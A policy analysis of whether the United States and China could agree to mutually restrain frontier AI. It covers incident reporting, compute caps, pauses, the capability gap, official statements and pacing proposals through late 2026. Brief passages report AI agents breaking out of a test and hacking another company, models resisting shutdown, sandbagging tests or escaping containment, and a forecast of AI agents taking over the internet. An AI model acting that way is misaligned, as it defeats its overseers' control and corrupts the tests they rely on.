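# Prospects for United States–China mutual restraint on frontier AI

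## What restraint would mean, and where the two countries stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work that produces them. Mutual restraint is any limit on it that the United States and China each accept on condition that the other does too, from a ban on a single use to a halt in training. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They did not agree to limit what either country builds.

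The question centres on the United States and China because they are far ahead of every other country in AI, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's general index came from the United States, and Chinese models followed some months behind. A limit on American developers alone would therefore let China catch up within months, while a limit on Chinese developers alone would not slow progress at the frontier.

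### Forms of restraint, from cheap to costly

The least demanding step two rival states can take is to report AI incidents to each other. Each government gives up some secrecy but keeps all its models. Neither needs to observe much of what the other does, although neither can tell whether a year without reports means that there were no incidents or that the other side concealed them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete version that came up at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July: a common list of incident types, one reporting format, and thresholds for what counts as urgent. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which made encounters between the American and Soviet navies less dangerous while the two countries remained adversaries.

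A state gives up more when it agrees to ban a particular use of AI. It keeps the model but forgoes one use of it, such as leaving a nuclear launch decision to software. Such a ban sets a red line, meaning a capability, behaviour or use of AI that the parties agree must not occur. Compliance is disproportionately hard to observe for the size of the concession, because the forbidden use may be a small piece of software inside a military command system, and outsiders may learn of it only from its effects. Bans aimed at third parties are easier to verify in one respect, since neither government has to inspect the other's forces. They may also suit Beijing better. Graylin and colleagues judge that a joint effort to keep cyber, biological and chemical tools from bad actors has better prospects there than a proposal about AI escaping human control.

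Under a testing rule, developers may not release a model until it has passed agreed tests. The state accepts slower releases and gives up secrecy about what its models can do. The other state would have to see the results and confirm that the model released is the one that was tested. China already makes developers pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the rules do not cover later changes, as Hajdari notes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Those reviews mainly cover politically sensitive content, so Beijing has the procedure but would need different tests.

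The United States can examine China's leading models more easily than China can examine American ones, because many of the Chinese models are open-weight. Their developers publish the parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter the models, so a foreign institute can test them without Beijing's permission. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers have jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. The leading American models are closed, so a Chinese institute could examine them only through the developer's interface.

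A cap on training compute limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps, that a developer may use to train one model. A state that accepts a cap gives up the most dependable way to get a stronger model, and an equal cap is a greater sacrifice for the side that uses more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have prohibited Grok 4 but allowed Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index with less than one eightieth of the compute. Such a cap is a form of pacing, which slows capability gains without stopping them. Distillation weakens it further, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from the compute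 used to train that model.

To check a cap, each state would have to know where the other's chips are and, which is harder, what they are being used for. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI, so an inspector who found a large data centre would still have to determine whether it was training a model or serving customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which those who sell or rent out chips record who uses them.

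The most demanding form of restraint is a pause, an agreed halt in training or deploying models above some level, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Each state would give up the next generation of models and the income and military uses they might bring. Each would also have to confirm that the other was not conducting a large training run in any data centre, at home or abroad, even though the same chips would still be serving users. A pause would not affect models whose weights developers have already published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that people can strip the safeguards from such models and run copies that no one can monitor.

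Much would depend on where the limits were set. If both countries stopped where they stood, China would be accepting second place for as long as the pause lasted. If they agreed on a common ceiling at the American level, Chinese developers could continue until they reached it, and the United States would give up its lead.

### Early and late pauses

An early pause begins before most decision-makers accept that the danger is severe, and while a decisive advantage (a lead large enough to settle the rivalry) still looks distant. Cheating gains little at that stage because a few months of secret work would not secure such a lead. The obstacle is that governments would have to give up profit and position now for protection against a danger that many of their own officials doubt.

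A late pause is one that begins when the danger has become plain and the side that cheats might gain a decisive advantage. Both governments would then want the race to stop, but each would also have its strongest reason yet to defect, and each would know this of the other. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain on the other party. Because the incentive to defect would be stronger, checks that were enough earlier would no longer be adequate.

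The two conditions in these definitions can change independently. An accident might convince both governments of the danger while decisive advantage still looked remote, which would make an agreement easier than in either standard case. Alternatively, decisive advantage might draw near while the danger was still disputed, which would combine the difficulties of both cases.

A country can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and current policy implied that a larger lead was always better. If Qian is right, no size of lead will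 by itself make Washington comfortable with slowing down. Under mutual restraint, both countries would slow, so the limit Amodei describes would no longer apply, but each would have to trust the other to keep to the agreement.

### Who would have to obey

Governments would sign an agreement, but it would limit work done by companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI draws mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. An American order to stop training could therefore go to data centre owners as well as to the laboratories.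 All of these companies are private, so Washington would need legal authority over them or their consent.

Chinese developers are also companies, but the state is more closely involved with them. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek, the best known, as partly state-owned. They report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, and that firms with plans abroad often resist. Laboratories follow the rules they are given and treat safety as a matter of compliance. An order to stop would probably have more immediate force from Beijing than from Washington. Compliance would be harder to verify in China because there are more developers to watch, although the field is shrinking. The Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. Local officials are judged by their superiors on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability,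 and most of these criteria give them a reason to protect a local laboratory.

### The capability gap

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about four months to well over a year. Epoch AI averages over many models, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, AISI, test particular ones. The most recent figure is in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in the trade publication Tom's Hardware.

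| Who gives the figure | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, quoted by CBS News | China and the United States, no measure given | September 2026 | "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
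| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, suite of benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 (Chinese) and Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag in months is the time between the leaders reaching a score and the follower reaching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that mark in November 2025. The scores are uncertain. Epoch's confidence range for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with its range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167), which came out three days later.

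The figures disagree partly because they compare different things. Epoch's four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models. The leading open models have mostly been Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so the figure is a usable proxy for the gap between the two countries, but not a direct measure of it. The gap also depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's broad suite but five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier.

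The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, but fell to ninth by mid-September because American developers had released newer models. By late November, after a change in the index's method, the best American model scored 65 points and the best Chinese model 47. Tom's Hardware expects China's lag to reach perhaps nine months as US chip export controls and new defences against distillation take effect.

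Percentages are the least helpful way to express the gap between the two countries, because they depend on where a scale begins and cannot be converted into time. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7% in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. The November scores of 65 and 47 differ by 28%.

Trump's figure exceeds every 2026 measurement in the table. It might hold for unreleased models, which these tests do not cover, but he cited no evidence for it. The measurements best fit a lead of roughly half a year, probably growing at the end of 2026.

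### Shares of compute

The gap in hardware is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs and production data, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which counts chips by owner rather than location, put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

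Neither share captures all the compute that Chinese laboratories use. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers also train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips that they access through partners abroad. That compute is neither located in China nor Chinese-owned, so a cap or a pause would have to cover data centres in third countries.

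The United States has seven times as much compute as China, so it could also move faster if an agreement collapsed. That gives Chinese negotiators a reason to fear a late pause, regardless of how the two countries' models compare on benchmarks.

### What the evidence can show

Public statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence. Trump gave his figure for the lead while explaining why he did not want to open American AI to China, and a Chinese state newspaper had its own reasons to print a small figure. A government can also refuse publicly while holding out for a better offer, so its refusal does not establish what it would accept in private.

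Agreements reveal more because they require concessions, and their weight depends on who took part. Diplomats call talks between officials track one, talks that mix officials with private experts track 1.5, and talks between private experts alone track two. Only track one talks can commit a state, but scientists in track two talks can agree to much more because they bind nobody. The texts they agree on show which limits experts on both sides find reasonable.

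A state's spending, export rules and decisions to release models show its priorities, because these choices cost money and rule out alternatives. But they show its priorities only under present conditions, in which neither side has promised anything. A state that is racing today may be willing to stop if its rival stopped, and its behaviour would look the same as that of a state that would race regardless.

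Formal models calculate what a party would gain by joining, keeping or breaking a pause, but the results are only as reliable as the payoffs they assume. Simulations and surveys rely instead on human judgement, usually from people who will not make the decision. Studies of verification can establish whether each party could check that the other is keeping an agreement, but not whether either government wants to make one.

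## What each government has said about slowing down

By late November 2026, neither government had publicly offered to slow frontier AI if the other did the same. American officials have discussed a pause and rejected it, mainly because they expect China to carry on. Chinese officials rarely mention a pause. They call for keeping AI under human control and for developing it faster, often in the same document. Washington has not said what it would do if China agreed to stop, and Beijing has not said whether keeping AI under control could ever mean slowing down.

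### Washington's objections to a pause

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration stated its general aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics quotes the phrase in a *Forum* (2026) on China's latest Five-Year Plan from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. An administration with that aim might accept a freeze that kept the United States ahead, but it could hardly accept a common ceiling that Chinese developers were free to reach.

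Two senior US officials have given the same reason for not pausing AI development, which is that China might not pause too. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then be subject to AI that China controlled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, was more definite at a public event on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

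The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, notes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* that Bessent's objection rests on China's refusal to cooperate. It gives an optimistic interpretation, that Chinese cooperation would change the American position, and a pessimistic one, that Washington would refuse to slow down anyway.

Trump's remarks fit the pessimistic interpretation better. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, said that the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, published in the Los Angeles Times. A leader who believes that winning in AI is decisive, and that his country is already ahead, would see little to gain from a joint halt even if China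 would accept and honour it.

He went further on 19 November, in a speech to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, short for super intelligence, has been the administration's name for AI in general since September. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* has the same wording, but Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist".

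The difference matters for mutual restraint because an objection to "globalist" rules applies most obviously to the United Nations and might leave room for a bilateral deal, whereas an objection to "robust" rules would cover American law too. In both versions, Trump also opposed anything that would "control" AI, which would include a compute cap or a pause, whoever negotiated it, but not necessarily an exchange of warnings about incidents. In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management, without saying how he would manage them.

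Trump's private position is harder to establish. He met Xi later that day, and the United States had not yet published an account of the talks when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* went out. The Chinese foreign ministry said that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions, and that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Trump was apparently willing to discuss some limits on the use of AI that afternoon, although he had rejected control of it in the morning.

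American officials have been most willing to discuss dangers from third parties. In late August, at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina, Bessent previewed an agenda for the talks with China that included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress, Washington had also suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither idea would restrict what a laboratory may train. The think tank sees another opening in the Carolina Principles, which the United States presented to G20 innovation ministers in early September and which reserve new regulation for novel problems. That reading is generous, because the principles are mainly meant to discourage new rules.

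A minority in Congress would go further than the administration. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres. This would be a halt by the United States alone, which is what Vance and Bessent objected to. In April 2026 he also took part in a public panel on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation, alongside the Chinese scientists Yi Zeng and Xue Lan. The panel came closer to mutual restraint, but nobody on it could commit a government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes from the discussion. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about AI more capable than humans.) Other members of Congress have demanded hearings on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

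### Beijing's language of control

Chinese officials have spoken about controlling AI for years, mostly to foreign audiences. The statements below all appear in MIRI's collection.

| Date | Speaker or body | Audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | UN Security Council | People must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments" |
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry, Global AI Governance Initiative | Other governments | China supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI |
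| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | "Reckless competition among countries" will produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Countries need a framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible" |
| July 2025 | Foreign ministry, Global AI Governance Action Plan | Other governments | Countries need "a widely recognized safety governance framework" |
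| September 2026 | TC260, the main cybersecurity and AI standards body | Chinese regulators and developers | Whether AI's progress "may exceed human anticipation and control" needs vigilance |

Zhang's stop button would stop a system that had gone wrong, and he did not suggest that anyone should press it yet, so he was not calling for a pause. Ding came closer to the reasoning behind mutual restraint, because he blamed competition between countries as well as the technology. But in the same speech he compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control, which presents safety as a way to go fast.

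China's fullest official treatment of loss of control is in a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the work (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Loss of control comes first in an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and developers should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" ready for extreme situations. The drafters also warn that terrorists could learn from AI systems how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they want developers to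 keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data.

Circuit breakers would shut down a running system but would not limit how capable the next one could be. The framework is also not binding, although Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They note that the framework covers nearly thirty risks, and that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content.

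Version 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026, says that AI is trending towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which may then do the same. According to MIRI, it also addresses reports of models that resist shutdown, deliberately underperform in tests or break out of containment. American laboratories had much the same worries that summer. The passage MIRI quotes ends with a call for "attention and vigilance" rather than a slowdown.

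The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and running to 2030, carries more political weight than the framework and emphasises speed. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and finds repeated calls to "accelerate". The planners want to win "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He concludes that the plan is strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan, except that the Chinese state takes a larger role. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes, in the same DigiChina forum, that the planners even propose to "explore" artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. References to it are sparse, though. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues that officials have steered companies towards what AI can do now and away from speculation about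 its future. If the leadership thinks the same way, it may see a pause meant to prevent superhuman AI as addressing a distant problem.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to the plan's idea of "trigger-based regulation", under which regulators let a technology develop and intervene quickly once concrete risks appear. She says China took this approach with its internet companies and has now taken it with generative AI. Applied to frontier AI, it would almost rule out an early pause but could allow a late one.

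The most prominent Chinese statement is the speech Xi gave in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, to an audience that included official representatives from more than 100 countries and international organisations. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made four main points, beginning with openness and innovation, followed by safety. He said governments should set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He ended the passage on safety by objecting to "overstretching the national security concept", which Fortune (2026) links to American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. Later he promised laws and ethical principles so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". He did not propose slower development in the speech.

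The conference's official statement, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), went slightly further. The eighth of its fifteen points advises that "Global leading AI enterprises should advance R&D with prudence". This is the closest China's public diplomacy came to pacing that year. However, the advice is addressed to companies and does not specify how much prudence is enough. It would also apply mainly to China's competitors, because most of the leading companies are American.

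China's minister of state security, like its diplomats and standards writers, has expressed concern about AI. In an article published shortly before the September summit, he called for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". His ministry handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, so he may have meant foreign spying as well as AI that escapes control.

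Xi repeated China's calls for both AI safety and wider AI adoption on 19 November. He told Trump that their countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He told APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider adoption.

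### The pacing proposals of 2026

Neither government faced a prominent proposal for a joint slowdown until the summer of 2026, when American AI companies and their employees made such proposals. By mid-September, both governments had responded publicly.

On 4 June, Anthropic made the general case for slowing down in a report titled *When AI Builds Itself*. The company warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and that progress could then outrun any government's ability to respond. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a sceptical analysis from Shanghai, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories slow or pause training frontier models so that institutions and research on making AI act as intended could catch up. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, because a laboratory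 that did so would fall behind its competitors. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had. In practice, that required both the United States and China. Anthropic cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that such checks can work, but conceded that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

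The Fudan analysis raises several practical objections. A company could claim to have stopped training but continue in a private data centre. Models improve so quickly that several generations might appear while diplomats negotiated. No agreement could cover every start-up, university and open-source group, of which there are thousands. This last objection is the least persuasive for frontier models, because training them takes large amounts of compute, most of which belongs to a few companies. The objection that hidden training is hard to detect is much more serious, and Anthropic accepts part of it.

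The analysis also questions Anthropic's motives. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion, and it released two new models on 9 June. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, made a similar accusation, arguing that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. The timing gives investors and officials a reason for suspicion, but it does not show whether a verified pause would work. The June releases were consistent with Anthropic's view that pausing unilaterally achieves little, though they also meant that the company had so far given up nothing for its proposal.

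The White House did not take up the idea. Two days before the report came out, it had issued an executive order that recognised national security risks from frontier models but relied on voluntary partnerships with developers rather than mandatory approval. OpenAI also did not endorse the idea at first, and argued that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development.

By early September the proposal had much wider support in the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. The signatories asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for pacing rather than a pause, and were particularly concerned about AI that builds AI, but did not say how pacing would work. OpenAI's chief scientist supported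 "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", and Anthropic said the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible. So when Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause, he was contradicting the country's two best-known AI developers as well as its critics of AI.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that pacing on a global scale would require cooperation with China, and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also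 asked Washington to stop Chinese developers from using data centres abroad.

The two demands are consistent from Amodei's point of view. He thinks the size of their lead limits how far democracies can slow down, so chip controls that lengthen the lead also give them more time for safety. The demands look different from Beijing, because a cap would ration compute, which a follower needs to catch up, and Amodei was asking the United States to keep compute scarce in China before any agreement existed. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to compute.

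The Chinese replies came within two days, and most were about the chip controls. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. On 14 September the commerce ministry described it as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, an accusation the ministry dismissed as groundless.

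Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated an essay by a company's chief executive as if it were American policy. Liu Shaoshan, one of the researchers the Global Times interviewed, offered a reason for doing so, arguing that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which is close to what Sacks had said in June. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, accused Amodei of accepting that pacing would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

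The foreign ministry was the most restrained. Asked about the essay at a regular press conference on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In the Associated Press's report of his answer, he did not say whether AI development should slow down.

China's response in September was therefore a poor test of whether it would slow down. Amodei had combined pacing, which Beijing might have considered, with chip controls, which it was certain to reject, and officials responded to the chip controls. An offer of pacing that left out chip controls or made them negotiable would have been a clearer test. Trump's reply was better evidence of the American position, because he saw no reason to slow down even though nothing in the essay would have put American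 companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

Around the start of September, before the essay appeared, the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) published a post that observers widely took as a signal of China's conditions for the coming talks. It set out two principles. The two sides would first have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules applied equally to its own companies, for example through investigations and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress says that China has also proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

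The think tank overstates its case when it argues that the United States already meets most of the condition about its own companies. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI from January 2028, and Washington had delayed the release of some American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones. But the audits were more than a year away and came from one state, and the federal framework for reviewing models was secret, so China could not judge it. The condition about genuine threats is more promising, because a red line requires agreement on which capabilities are dangerous. However, a broadcaster's post is not an offer from the government. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Xi reached the White House on 24 September, he proposed that the two countries continue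 their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Both are among the less demanding forms of restraint.

### Two readings of Beijing's language

MIRI takes China's statements as signs of real concern. It claims in a memo that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, and that prominent Chinese figures want to coordinate on the problem. On a rival interpretation, China's talk of controlling AI serves its diplomacy and its effort to catch up, by making it look responsible to countries that might buy its technology and by presenting American chip controls as an obstacle to safety.

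The best evidence that the Chinese government is really concerned is in documents written mainly for domestic readers. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly for Chinese officials and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect what its drafters believe. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, a few days before the UN General Assembly, where it would have attracted more attention abroad, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer also consider evidence the other way, since an official English translation and several references to international cooperation suggest a diplomatic purpose. The same reasoning applies to version 3.0, because a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to tell its own engineers about models that resist shutdown.

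The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to worry, since an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. The Center for American Progress suspects that the party sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, because the party believes it has Chinese laboratories under control. If so, the concern is real but does not lead to mutual restraint, because the party would want the United States to slow down and would see less need for China to do the same.

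Xi's speech is more ambiguous than MIRI's quotations suggest. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin identifies it as his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. But she warns that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She is not sure that China's leaders share international AI safety researchers' fear that an AI system could pursue goals its makers did not intend. An essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech pointed to a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. The July version of MIRI's memo introduced Xi's words as a warning that AI "could escape human control". The October version dropped that phrase but kept the quotation, in which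 Xi calls for measures against loss of control without saying how likely it is.

A good deal of evidence also supports the diplomatic reading. China used the Shanghai conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the same forum, describes Chinese open-source models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Talk of safety helps to win those countries as customers. Schaefer takes Xi's speech to mean that China is not yet ready to give up that chance, despite the safety concerns.

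The idea that Beijing uses safety to slow down the leader is less convincing. If that were the aim, Chinese leaders would probably have talked most about danger when China was furthest behind, because they had most to gain from a pause then. But according to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority when Chinese models lagged badly, and paid more attention to it as the models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". The replies to Amodei also count against the idea, because a government that wanted above all to slow American laboratories could have welcomed his call for pacing and rejected only the chip controls. When Chinese officials do use safety to help China catch up, they use it to argue for access to chips.

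Chinese officials can fear losing control of AI and still want chips, customers and influence. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that China had invested heavily in AI while talking more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. Even proof that the officials' fear is sincere would not show that they support a pause. They propose monitoring, emergency response, testing and the ability to shut a system down, and a government can adopt all of these while training larger models. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China still gave development more weight than risk, in both words and actions, and the 2026 Five-Year Plan gives no reason to revise that judgement. MIRI's evidence is a better reason to expect cooperation on warnings and tests than to expect a halt.

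Public statements cannot show how either government would respond to a specific offer. Bessent's claim that China would not pause is a prediction that Chinese officials have neither confirmed nor denied. Trump's refusals may partly be a bargaining position, and Beijing has little reason to offer a concession while it faces new chip controls. Current statements are also a poor guide to a late pause, because both governments made them while many officials still doubted the danger and the American lead was roughly half a year. A serious accident could change what they say within days, as the July incidents changed what OpenAI would endorse. In September the Center for American Progress urged American negotiators to ask China directly whether it was open to pacing. If they have asked, neither government has published the answer.

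## What the two governments have agreed

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders made a handful of commitments to each other on AI. Most are promises to talk or to warn, and two concern military use. None is a treaty, and those with defined content do not limit what either country may train or release.

After a summit, each government normally publishes its own account, known as a readout, and the two often differ. A commitment that both governments report in similar words is better evidence of agreement than one that appears in only one readout. An official's remark in an interview is weaker evidence still, because the other government has not endorsed it and may not accept the wording.

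### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi opened the official track when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Both governments said they would hold talks on AI, and the White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. The leaders did not announce a date or agenda.

Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

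Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts. A May 2026 article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats the Lima understanding as a product of the Geneva talks.

The understanding covers only the final decision. AI could still analyse warning data, propose targets or recommend a launch, as long as a person decided. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views the newsletter summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to add detailed rules to the Lima understanding for assessing risk and keeping control, and to extend it to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Each government probably gave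 up little at Lima, since neither is known to have wanted software to make the launch decision. Neither can check the other's compliance without looking inside its command systems.

### Beijing, May 2026

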